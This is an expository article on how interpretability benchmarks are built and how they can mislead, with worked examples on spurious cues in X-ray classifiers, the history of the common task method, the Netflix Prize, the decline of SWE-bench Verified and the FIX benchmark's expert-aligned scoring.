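# Interpretability benchmarks built from practical tasks, and how they direct research

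## What an interpretability benchmark consists of

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Most of these models are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules their developers wrote, so often nobody knows why they behave as they do. An interpretability method is a technique for explaining or predicting a model's behaviour, often from the intermediate numbers the model computes. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric that researchers use to compare these methods.

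The people who need explanations are practitioners, such as an auditor who has to approve a model or a developer looking for the cause of a fault. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) builds their needs into the aim of the field. It defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Even an elegant explanation falls short of this definition if it helps nobody predict or repair anything, and researchers can measure whether an explanation helps.

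### The methods, and why case studies do not rank them

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Most of the methods start there.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to change its output. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They test the claim by switching components off or swapping in activations from a different input. These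 are all white-box tools, which use the model's internals. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, and the simplest is to ask the model a question and read the answer.

Much of the published evidence for interpretability methods consists of case studies, in which a researcher applies a method to one model and one behaviour and reports the result. The results can be striking, but they don't show a practitioner which of two methods to use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers tend to pick examples on which their method does well, and may leave out the failures. Many never compare the method with a simple baseline, such as a behavioural test or the same procedure on random activations. Researchers also use different measures for methods that could all be used to steer a model. They judge an SAE by how accurately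 and sparsely it reconstructs the activations, a circuit by how much of the behaviour it recovers, and a steering method by how far the output moves.

People are poor judges of explanations by eye, so looking harder at the examples doesn't help much. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of metrics for explanations, gives the example of a heatmap meant to mark the parts of a photograph that led a model to answer "bird". If the marked region looks wrong, the model may be relying on the wrong part of the picture, or the model may be fine and the heatmap faulty. A region that looks right doesn't settle the matter either. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people read quite different meanings into the same direction in its activations, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from, and each reading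 looked convincing by itself.

Case studies are still a sensible way to introduce a method. But to choose between methods, researchers need to compare them on examples that the methods' inventors didn't pick, with answers that can be checked.

### From a practical question to a score

*Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues (NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, 2021), describes a medical case that shows what a practical question looks like. Researchers had trained classifiers to recognise a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the classifiers scored well. But most of the training X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifiers had learned to detect the tube. They failed disproportionately on new cases, where a diagnosis is useful. A cue like the tube, which accompanies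 the right answer in the training data but should play no part in the reasoning, is called a spurious cue.

To build a benchmark for tools that catch this fault, a researcher first names the user and the decision. The user might be a hospital's auditor, who must decide for each classifier on offer whether to accept it or send it for a full clinical inspection. For that decision, the auditor needs to know only whether the network relies on the tube, not everything about how it works.

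The next step is to choose a task that stands for the decision. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a chain in which a task represents an abstract phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score is used to support a claim about the phenomenon. Its checklist first asks builders to define the phenomenon precisely and acknowledge what the definition leaves out. Here the task could be to answer yes or no, for each classifier, to whether it relies on chest drains. A builder should acknowledge that this is narrower than the auditor's job, which includes worrying about cues that nobody has thought of yet.

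How closely a benchmark's task matches the real job depends partly on money. Dembinsky and colleagues use a well-known scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, which has three kinds of evaluation. In the most expensive kind, the intended users do their real tasks using the explanations. Testing laypeople on simplified tasks costs less, and scoring the explanations with a formula, without involving people, costs the least. Benchmark builders mostly avoid the most expensive kind. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

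A benchmark also needs ground truth, the known right answer against which to score a method's output. This is hard to get in interpretability because nobody wrote down why a trained network does what it does. A builder can plant the answer, for instance by training some classifiers on data in which the tube accompanies the diagnosis and others on data in which it does not. A stricter option, for very small models, is to compile a simple program directly into the network's weights, so that the mechanism is known exactly.

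Expert labels are an alternative, but they can be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used explanations of circuits from published papers as the answer key for an AI system that performs the same kind of analysis. According to one of those papers, a component of a small language model picks out the previous token (a word or part of a word). Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 examples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. A system that disagreed with the key on this point would have lost marks even though it might have been correct.

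Finally, a benchmark can use the model's later behaviour as ground truth. *Pando* (2026) scores a method by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with using black-box tools alone. This avoids having to decide which explanation is true, but a method may predict well and still explain little.

A metric turns the outputs into a number. It is nearly always a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the usefulness one cares about. Barez and colleagues propose one that stays fairly close to the user. Show people the explanations, ask them to predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen, and compare them with people who had no explanation:

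utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

If people predict correctly 70% of the time with the explanation and 65% without it, the explanation raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points. But studies with people are expensive, which gives benchmark builders a strong reason to use automatic scores instead.

The subtraction in that formula includes a baseline, a simple method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. An obvious baseline for the auditor is to paint the tube out of the X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. This requires no interpretability, and a white-box tool that can't do better is of little use to the auditor. Weak baselines have caused problems in other parts of machine learning. Liao and colleagues report that in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, a carefully tuned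 version of an older technique outperformed all the newer methods it was compared with.

The builder also has to hold out a test set that competitors never see, so that nobody can fit a method to it. In interpretability, answers can also leak through the scientific literature. Haklay and colleagues built their system on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and found signs that it had memorised the published analysis for at least one of their six tasks. Such a system can produce the correct explanation even if its experiments don't support it. A published answer key is therefore a poor test for any method that uses a language model.

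The last part of a benchmark is its rules for submission. These set whether competitors may read the weights and activations or only send inputs and look at outputs, how much computing time and how many attempts they get, and who runs the code. Such rules can decide the ranking. Liao and colleagues describe a branch of image recognition in which newer methods appeared to be well ahead until other researchers gave every method the same network architecture and tuning budget. The differences between the best methods then shrank to almost nothing. Speech and language researchers had combined shared data, a fixed metric and a hidden test decades earlier, in what is known as the common task method.

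### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder assembles 20 X-ray classifiers, 10 of which rely on the chest drain. Tool A flags 9 of the 10 faulty classifiers and raises 5 false alarms. Tool B flags 7 and raises none.

Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are correct, which is 9 out of 14 for A and 7 out of 7 for B. Recall is the share of the faulty classifiers that the tool flags: 9 out of 10 for A, 7 out of 10 for B. Benchmarks often combine the two in a single number, F1:

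F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.75 for A and 0.82 for B, so a leaderboard that ranks by F1 puts B first.

The auditor might give a missed faulty classifier a weight of 10, because it leaves patients without a diagnosis, and a false alarm a weight of 1, because it leads to one unnecessary inspection. Tool A misses one faulty classifier and raises five false alarms, for a total of 15. Tool B misses three and raises no false alarms, for a total of 30. The auditor should prefer Tool A, even though Tool B has the higher F1 score.

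| | Faulty classifiers flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9 of 10 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Tool B | 7 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 30 |
| Flag everything | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 10 |

F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, but the auditor doesn't consider them equally bad. Of these two tools, A is the better choice only if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

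The last row of the table is a baseline that requires no tool. Sending all 20 classifiers for inspection misses nothing and costs less than using either tool, even with 10 unnecessary inspections. A leaderboard with only A and B would not show this. At these costs, A is worth using only if the auditor can't inspect all 20. A would also have the lowest total cost if a miss cost between 2.5 and 5 times as much as a false alarm.

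### How a score can mislead

Liao and colleagues sort the evaluation failures they collected into two groups. The first group concerns internal validity, which is whether the measurement is sound within the benchmark itself. These failures include differences between implementations of supposedly the same method, errors in the test set, overfitting to a reused test set, and weak baselines. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. The benchmark's size matters too. With only 20 models, missing one more classifier would have lowered tool B's F1 to 0.75, the same as tool A's.

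External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other settings, including real use. Liao and colleagues trace failures of external validity to mismatches in the metric or the data. The auditor's problem with F1 was a mismatch in the metric. The invented benchmark also has a mismatch in the data, because half its classifiers were faulty, which is unlikely in a real market. Suppose the auditor faces 200 classifiers, 10 of them faulty, and both tools perform at the same rates as before. Tool A still misses one, but it now raises a false alarm on half of the 190 sound classifiers, so its cost rises to 105. Tool B's cost is still 30. The auditor should switch to B, even though the tools and the cost of each error haven't changed.

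Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score measures what its authors claim it measures. If the builder trained the 10 faulty classifiers with slightly different software settings from the 10 sound ones, a tool could flag every faulty classifier by detecting traces of those settings, without ever detecting a chest drain. Repeating the measurement would give the same perfect score, but that score would be no evidence about spurious cues.

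One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree less with those of benchmarks for something else (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The rankings from one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias tests. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

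All of these problems can get worse with time, because competitors respond to the score. Goodhart's law holds that once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after monetary statistics broke down once central banks had adopted them as targets; the familiar wording is Strathern's, from 1997. For AI benchmarks, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the mechanism as a weakening correlation between the score and the ability behind it. A score is informative as long as the two rise and fall together, but training on leaked test items or reporting only the good results raises the score without improving the ability. Benchmark drift is the gap that opens between what earns a high score and what helps in real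 use.

The law does not always apply. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no overfitting in some popular test sets that researchers have reused for a decade, including ImageNet and those of more than 100 public competitions on the Kaggle website. But those studies only tested whether high scores hold up on new examples of the same kind, under the same metric. Competitors on the F1 leaderboard above would have an incentive to copy tool B, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Their scores could hold up on a new batch of 20 classifiers while the auditor's costs went up.

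## The common task method in speech and language research

In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the common task method, in which many teams compete on the same data under the same metric. Most of machine learning now works this way. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) traces the method to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which wanted to get past roadblocks in both fields.

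The statistician David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes the three parts of the common task method: a public training dataset, competitors who each infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs the rules on test data that the competitors can't see. Donoho considers the method crucial to the success of predictive modelling and thinks it has had too little credit.

### How the field regained its funding

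Researchers had shared test data on a small scale before DARPA's programme. Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method had recognised 78.4% of characters in its inventors' own test, but recognised only 19.6% in the Bell Labs data. Bledsoe, one of those inventors, then trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman mailed the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete than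 his.

The larger programmes of the 1960s had no such check. DARPA gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the results fell far short of the promises. John Pierce, a vice-president at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that speech researchers behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He objected to their methods as much as their results. The researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from the failures. From 1975 to 1986 the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation.

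Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding for speech and language research in 1986. Every project would have a precisely defined task and a numerical measure of success, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would produce the test data and score the results. According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

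For speech recognition the main metric was the word error rate, which compares a system's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

A system that hears "do not open the door" and writes "do open the door" has dropped one of five words, a word error rate of 20%. Dropping "the" instead would give the same rate, although only dropping "not" reverses the meaning. The word error rate was therefore a proxy metric with an obvious flaw, but anyone could compute it and nobody could argue away a bad score.

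Many people disliked the arrangement. Some engineers thought the project was impossible and doubted that measurement would change that, and some researchers complained that it felt like being back in first grade. Yet people who had objected to an official test twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. The tasks got harder as systems improved, and the vocabulary in the speech tests grew from 1,000 words to 64,000. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual series of workshops around shared language tasks.

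The sponsor's needs shaped the tasks. Much of the field worked on translation into English, which suited agencies that wanted to know what the rest of the world was saying. Microsoft, which wanted to sell products abroad, had more use for translation out of English.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its film recommendation system by 10%. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and the system, Cinematch, predicted the ratings they would give to films they hadn't yet seen. The metric was the root mean squared error:

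RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Squaring makes a two-star error count as much as four one-star errors. Cinematch had an error of about 0.95 stars, and the prize required about 0.86.

Orr and Kang treat the contest as the point when benchmarking became a sport. Netflix released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, far more data than academics could usually get. Over 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, in about 40,000 teams that included professors, PhD students and hobbyists. A public leaderboard showed each team's progress towards the 10% target, and competitors kept refreshing it in the final hours. Netflix kept a second test set private.

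A team led by AT&T researchers, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the threshold in June 2009. Its system combined 104 algorithms through a neural network. Netflix paid the prize but never used the system, because its engineers concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007, so by then it could see what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished. This made predicting star ratings much less useful.

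Netflix benefited from the contest by putting two component algorithms from a 2007 entry into service. The later gains, for which it paid the prize, were real improvements on the contest's metric, but that metric left out the cost of running the system and became less relevant to the business over time.

### Why a shared task draws effort

A common test lets a researcher run a new method once and read the rivals' scores off the leaderboard. Without one, the researcher has to rebuild the rival methods, run them all on some dataset and convince reviewers that the comparison was fair. Somebody still has to collect and label the data for a common test, but only once. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that a rich institution can pay for this work and so lower the barrier for everybody else.

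Easy comparison especially helps newcomers. A hobbyist with no publications would have struggled to get Netflix's engineers to read a proposal, but the Netflix Prize leaderboard ranked entries by error, regardless of who submitted them.

The common task method also lets researchers detect and publish small gains. If every team used its own data, nobody could tell an improvement of half a percentage point from a slightly easier test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the case for a new machine learning algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. A problem with a leaderboard is therefore more likely to lead to a paper than one without, which gives PhD students a reason to choose it.

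Common tasks also help funders, who can watch an error rate fall from year to year without understanding the methods or trusting the researchers' own accounts. DARPA had no such way to track progress before Wayne.

Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that a field speeds up when it combines shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and challenges with a metric and a leaderboard. When the leading team publishes its code, its rivals can start from there the next day; otherwise they learn only that somebody has done better, not how. He puts the Netflix Prize and some of DARPA's own contests in the category of challenges without shared code. With shared data and code but no challenge, researchers can check each other's work, but nothing prompts many of them to work on improving the same score.

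Ease of use can also spread a method that isn't the best. Donoho watched this happen with Seurat, a software package for analysing the genetic activity of single cells. His biologist colleague at first wondered whether to trust it, but a few meetings later insisted that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Donoho concluded that Seurat had spread mainly because it was easier to run than competing tools.

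Most of this account is argument. The contests' records show that many people entered and that scores improved, but not that the common task method caused the improvement, because nobody has run the same field with and without it. Donoho even argues that if deep learning had never taken off, some other technique would have made similar progress under the same conditions. He cites earlier contests in which older techniques reached human-level performance on faces, fingerprints and speech. But the fields he discusses also received enormous sums of money, and he estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. His evidence can't separate the effects of funding and computing from the effect of the common task method.

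Protein research suggests that a common task isn't enough by itself. Since 1994 biologists have run CASP, a contest held roughly every two years to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Progress was gradual for more than two decades, until researchers brought in new ideas from machine learning and the scores jumped. The work behind that jump won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. The contest let everyone see at once how well the ideas worked, but it didn't produce them. Unlike the star ratings, the predicted shapes were also something scientists wanted for their own sake.

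The method can also work when the goal is to find hidden structure. This matters for interpretability, which had its own shared task in 2025. Donoho describes a challenge, supported by the drug company Eli Lilly, for statistical methods that identify subgroups of patients in clinical trials. Nobody knows the true subgroups in real trial data, so the organisers generated artificial data from secret models and scored the more than 100 competitors on whether they recovered the subgroups built into it. Planting a fault in an X-ray classifier provides a known answer in the same way.

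### Fewer datasets, from fewer institutions

Researchers stay with a benchmark for the same reasons they adopt it. A new dataset may suit a problem better, but it has no leaderboard or well-known rivals to beat, so a good score on it impresses few people.

Koch and colleagues measured how far this has gone. In June 2021 they downloaded the records of Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine learning papers and the datasets they used. For their main analysis they took 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, which together accounted for 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. They described the concentration within each task by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

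G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) corrects a bias in small samples. A value of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. If a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, the corrected coefficient is 0.60.

That was also the median coefficient for a task in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration grew more slowly in language research, where the common task method began, and not every version of the analysis showed an increase there.

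Researchers also often use datasets created for a different task. In half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers did so. The median share was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language research. In image generation, just 7.49% of papers tested on data designed for image generation. In the median task, most of the datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones.

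A third analysis found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 dataset uses. The count left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image collections, because the researchers' source had no record of the dissertation that introduced them. Including them would have reduced the number of institutions to seven. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

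A common task requires some concentration, since methods tested on different data can't be compared directly. The records are also incomplete and favour recent papers. Koch and colleagues argue that the twelve institutions steer what everyone else works on through this concentration, but acknowledge that proving it was beyond the scope of their paper.

### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

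When a field relies on a few benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks can change which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested this on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that ranks models by their average score. The paper recalculated the ranking of more than 55 models for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with each other on the top three or top five places.

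The result has limits. Many of the models were variants of one design, the transformer, so narrow margins probably decided many of the rankings. About 50 of the models never came first on any selection of four tasks. The choice of tasks decided only which of the good models won. Even that can direct research, because the winner attracts follow-up work, tuning and citations, and then improves faster than its rivals.

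Averaging is also a problem for practitioners who need a model for only one task, because a model that is excellent at that task and poor at the others gets a low average. In fields without an agreed suite, such as recommender systems, researchers can instead pick the tests on which their own method does well.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he asks why they worked anyway. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, despite the standard advice in statistics textbooks to keep test data hidden. This should have made the scores meaningless.

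He answers that the rankings held up even though the scores did not. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models stays much the same. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. As a harder test, researchers built the ImageNot dataset from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but making it otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

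This evidence comes from image classifiers, so interpretability researchers can't assume it applies to their work. In the invented X-ray example, tool A was better than tool B when half the classifiers were faulty, but worse when only one in twenty was. The auditor also needs to know whether the best tool is good enough to be worth using, which a stable ranking doesn't show.

According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, if the aim is to rank methods and the annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per example and accept the errors. The money saved on second labels can pay for more examples.

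Hardt doesn't expect the old stability to last in the era of language models. Suites of many tasks have to combine several rankings into one, and no method of doing so is free of faults. Adding weak models can even change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place across three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the other, so A leads. Then two weaker models, C and D, enter:

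| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place among all four | Average place with only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 | – |
| Model D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 | – |

C and D come last on two tasks but push A down to fourth on the remaining one, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of places, as SuperGLUE does, avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which tasks are in the suite.

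Leaked test questions can also change how models rank, because a worse model may score higher if it has had more training on the test material. Hardt suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

### The life of SWE-bench

Dehghani and colleagues describe the typical life cycle of a benchmark. Someone proposes it, and it either catches on or fades. If it catches on, researchers compete on it until they solve it or stop making meaningful progress, and often someone then releases a revised version. SWE-bench, a test of whether language models can do a programmer's job, went through all of these stages between 2023 and 2026.

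Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and users report faults, known as issues. They collected 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects. Human programmers had already fixed each issue and supplied tests for the fix. A model receives the issue's description and the project's code, and has to change the code. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that already passed still pass. Both the tasks and the ground truth therefore came from practitioners' real work. At the start, the best model solved about 2% of the issues.

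Some of the issues in SWE-bench were too vague to solve, and some of the tests rejected good solutions. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that professional developers had screened for these faults. The best score rose from about 33% at release to about 80% by the end of 2025. Developers of new models routinely quoted their results on it.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability and stopped reporting scores on it. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

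The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and a problem with a faulty test is more likely to be in that group. The 59% fault rate therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit implies at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because models may still pass a flawed test.

Flawed tests and leaked problems make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the issue, a model that works out its own solution will fail but one that remembers the human programmer's fix will pass, so the score on such problems reflects memory more than skill.

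The known flaws affect too few problems to explain the whole rise from 33% to 80%, although nobody has shown how much of it came from leaked answers. The flaws distorted comparisons between models far more at the end than at the beginning. When the best model failed two problems in three, a few dozen faulty tests made little difference. Once the best model failed only about 100 of the 500 problems, the 82 or more faulty ones could account for most of the remaining failures.

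## FIX, a benchmark whose criteria come from domain experts

SWE-bench took its tasks from work that programmers were already doing. Most interpretability methods weren't designed for an existing practical task. Researchers designed them to do well on narrow technical measures, such as how much a prediction changes when someone hides the pixels that a method marked as important. They then claimed that the methods would help people debug models or trust them. Nobody can test such a claim until someone specifies who will use the method and for what problem.

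A more modest approach is to treat each interpretability method as a diagnostic tool. An X-ray shows a broken bone, and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm. Each is useful for a particular problem, though a doctor can't determine from either one whether the patient is healthy. A researcher and a user can work through three steps to find out what a method is useful for.

### From a use case to an evaluation

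The first step is to define the problem. Suppose a data scientist wants to debug a model that finds objects in photographs. Debugging could mean many things, so a researcher asks which fault worries her. She suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever it detects a person, which they can test.

The second step is to choose methods, after checking that simpler tools don't solve the problem. The two also have to agree on what a method's output means. For example, one kind of method finds the smallest change to a photograph that would stop the model from detecting a racket. Concluding that the model relied most on the changed region requires an additional assumption.

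The third step is to evaluate whether an explanation is faithful and whether it is useful. It is faithful if it correctly describes the aspect of the model it is meant to describe, and useful if the data scientist can solve her problem with it. A faithful explanation can still be useless to her. To test usefulness with little effort, the researcher can train some models on photographs in which rackets and people always appear together, train others on photographs in which they don't, and check whether the explanations differ. Data scientists then use the explanations to try to pick out the faulty models. If the methods with the best technical scores also help people most, researchers have a reason to rely on the technical score next time.

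*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) bases its criteria on experts' knowledge. It does not test whether experts do anything better with the results, a check that benchmark builders often skip.

### Six settings and their criteria

FIX ("Features Interpretable to eXperts") addresses a weakness of feature attribution, a popular family of methods that score each part of an input by its importance to the prediction. In a photograph the parts are pixels, but surgeons think about organs, so they learn little from hearing that a particular pixel matters. FIX therefore tests methods that group pixels, words or moments in time, and scores how well the groups match the concepts that experts use.

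| Setting | Inputs | What makes a good group |
|---|---|---|
| Mass maps | 110,000 simulated maps of matter in the universe | Only voids (regions with little matter) or only clusters (dense regions) |
| Supernovae | 7,848 simulated records of brightness over time | A period when brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line, with few gaps in the data |
| Politeness | 22,800 conversation snippets in four languages | Words close in meaning to one category of polite or rude language, such as apologies |
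| Emotion | 58,000 Reddit comments | Words with a strong and similar emotional content |
| Chest X-rays | 28,868 images | One anatomical structure, such as the heart |
| Gallbladder surgery | 1,015 images from surgical videos | One of the structures that surgeons use to judge where to cut |

The surgical setting has the clearest practical purpose. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, and the operation can injure the bile duct. Before doing anything irreversible, surgeons look for the critical view of safety, in which they can identify the structures around the gallbladder. The FIX data include surgeons' outlines of the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, the area between them where much of the danger is.

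Cosmologists use mass maps to estimate the average density of matter in the universe and how unevenly that matter is spread. Neural networks can predict both numbers from a map, and cosmologists want to know which structures, such as voids and clusters, the predictions depend on. A formula, rather than a person, labels these structures. It counts a pixel as part of a void if its density is below the average, and as part of a cluster if its density is more than three standard deviations above the average.

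Experts' involvement in FIX varied more than its name suggests. According to the research group's blog, DebugML, explicit labels are expensive and exist for only two of the six settings, surgery and chest X-rays. Jin and colleagues couldn't find an X-ray dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so those labels came from a pretrained model rather than directly from radiologists. The model outlined 14 structures that radiologists commonly mention in reports. The psychology criteria draw on published word lists and a 1980 model of emotion. Jin and colleagues report working directly with experts in every setting, but the paper lists affiliations in computer science, physics and astronomy, and surgery, and none in radiology or psychology.

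### How FIXScore works

The score starts with a function, ExpertAlign, that rates a single group between 0 and 1. Where experts' labels exist, it measures the overlap between the proposed group g and the labelled group g* that fits it best:

ExpertAlign(g, x) = the highest value, over all g*, of |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|

Here x is the input. The top of the fraction counts the pixels that the two groups share, and the bottom counts those in either group. Each pixel then receives the average rating of the proposed groups that contain it, or 0 if none does. FIXScore is the average over all d pixels:

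FIXScore(G, x) = (1/d) × Σᵢ (average of ExpertAlign(g, x) over the groups g in G that contain pixel i)

In an invented example, an image has eight pixels in a row. A surgeon has labelled pixels 1 to 4 as liver and pixels 5 and 6 as gallbladder. A method produces two groups. Group A contains pixels 1 to 4 and matches the liver exactly, so its rating is 1. Group B contains pixels 4 to 7. It and the gallbladder share two pixels and together cover four, so Group B's rating is 0.5.

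| Pixel | Groups containing it | Pixel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | 1 each |
| 4 | A and B | 0.75 |
| 5, 6, 7 | B | 0.5 each |
| 8 | none | 0 |

The pixel scores add up to 5.25, and dividing by eight gives a FIXScore of 0.66.

For the four settings without labels, FIX replaces the overlap with a formula and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. On mass maps, a group's rating is the share of its pixels that belong to voids or clusters, multiplied by a purity score that falls when the group mixes the two. This lets FIX apply one framework to images, text and measurements over time. Jin and colleagues warn that scores from different settings still can't be compared, because each setting has its own data and version of ExpertAlign.

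### A trivial method wins on surgery

Jin and colleagues tested standard ways of dividing each kind of input into groups. For images these included a plain grid, two older algorithms that group similar neighbouring pixels (Quickshift and Watershed), and Segment Anything (SAM), a large model trained to outline objects. They cut the supernova records into equal slices of time and the text into words, phrases or sentences. In all six settings they also ran clustering, which merges similar pieces of the input, and Archipelago, which looks for features that jointly affect a neural network's output. For comparison they scored random groups and a single group containing the whole input.

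| Setting | Whole input | Random groups | Best standard method | Clustering | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (SAM) | 0.284 | 0.327 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) | 0.263 | 0.215 |
| Mass maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) | 0.552 | 0.554 |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.056 (slices) | 0.262 | 0.257 |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (words) | 0.668 | 0.677 |
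| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (words) | 0.091 | 0.053 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge and that the field needs new ones. They see promise in the general methods, which came close to the best standard method in several settings and far outperformed it on supernovae.

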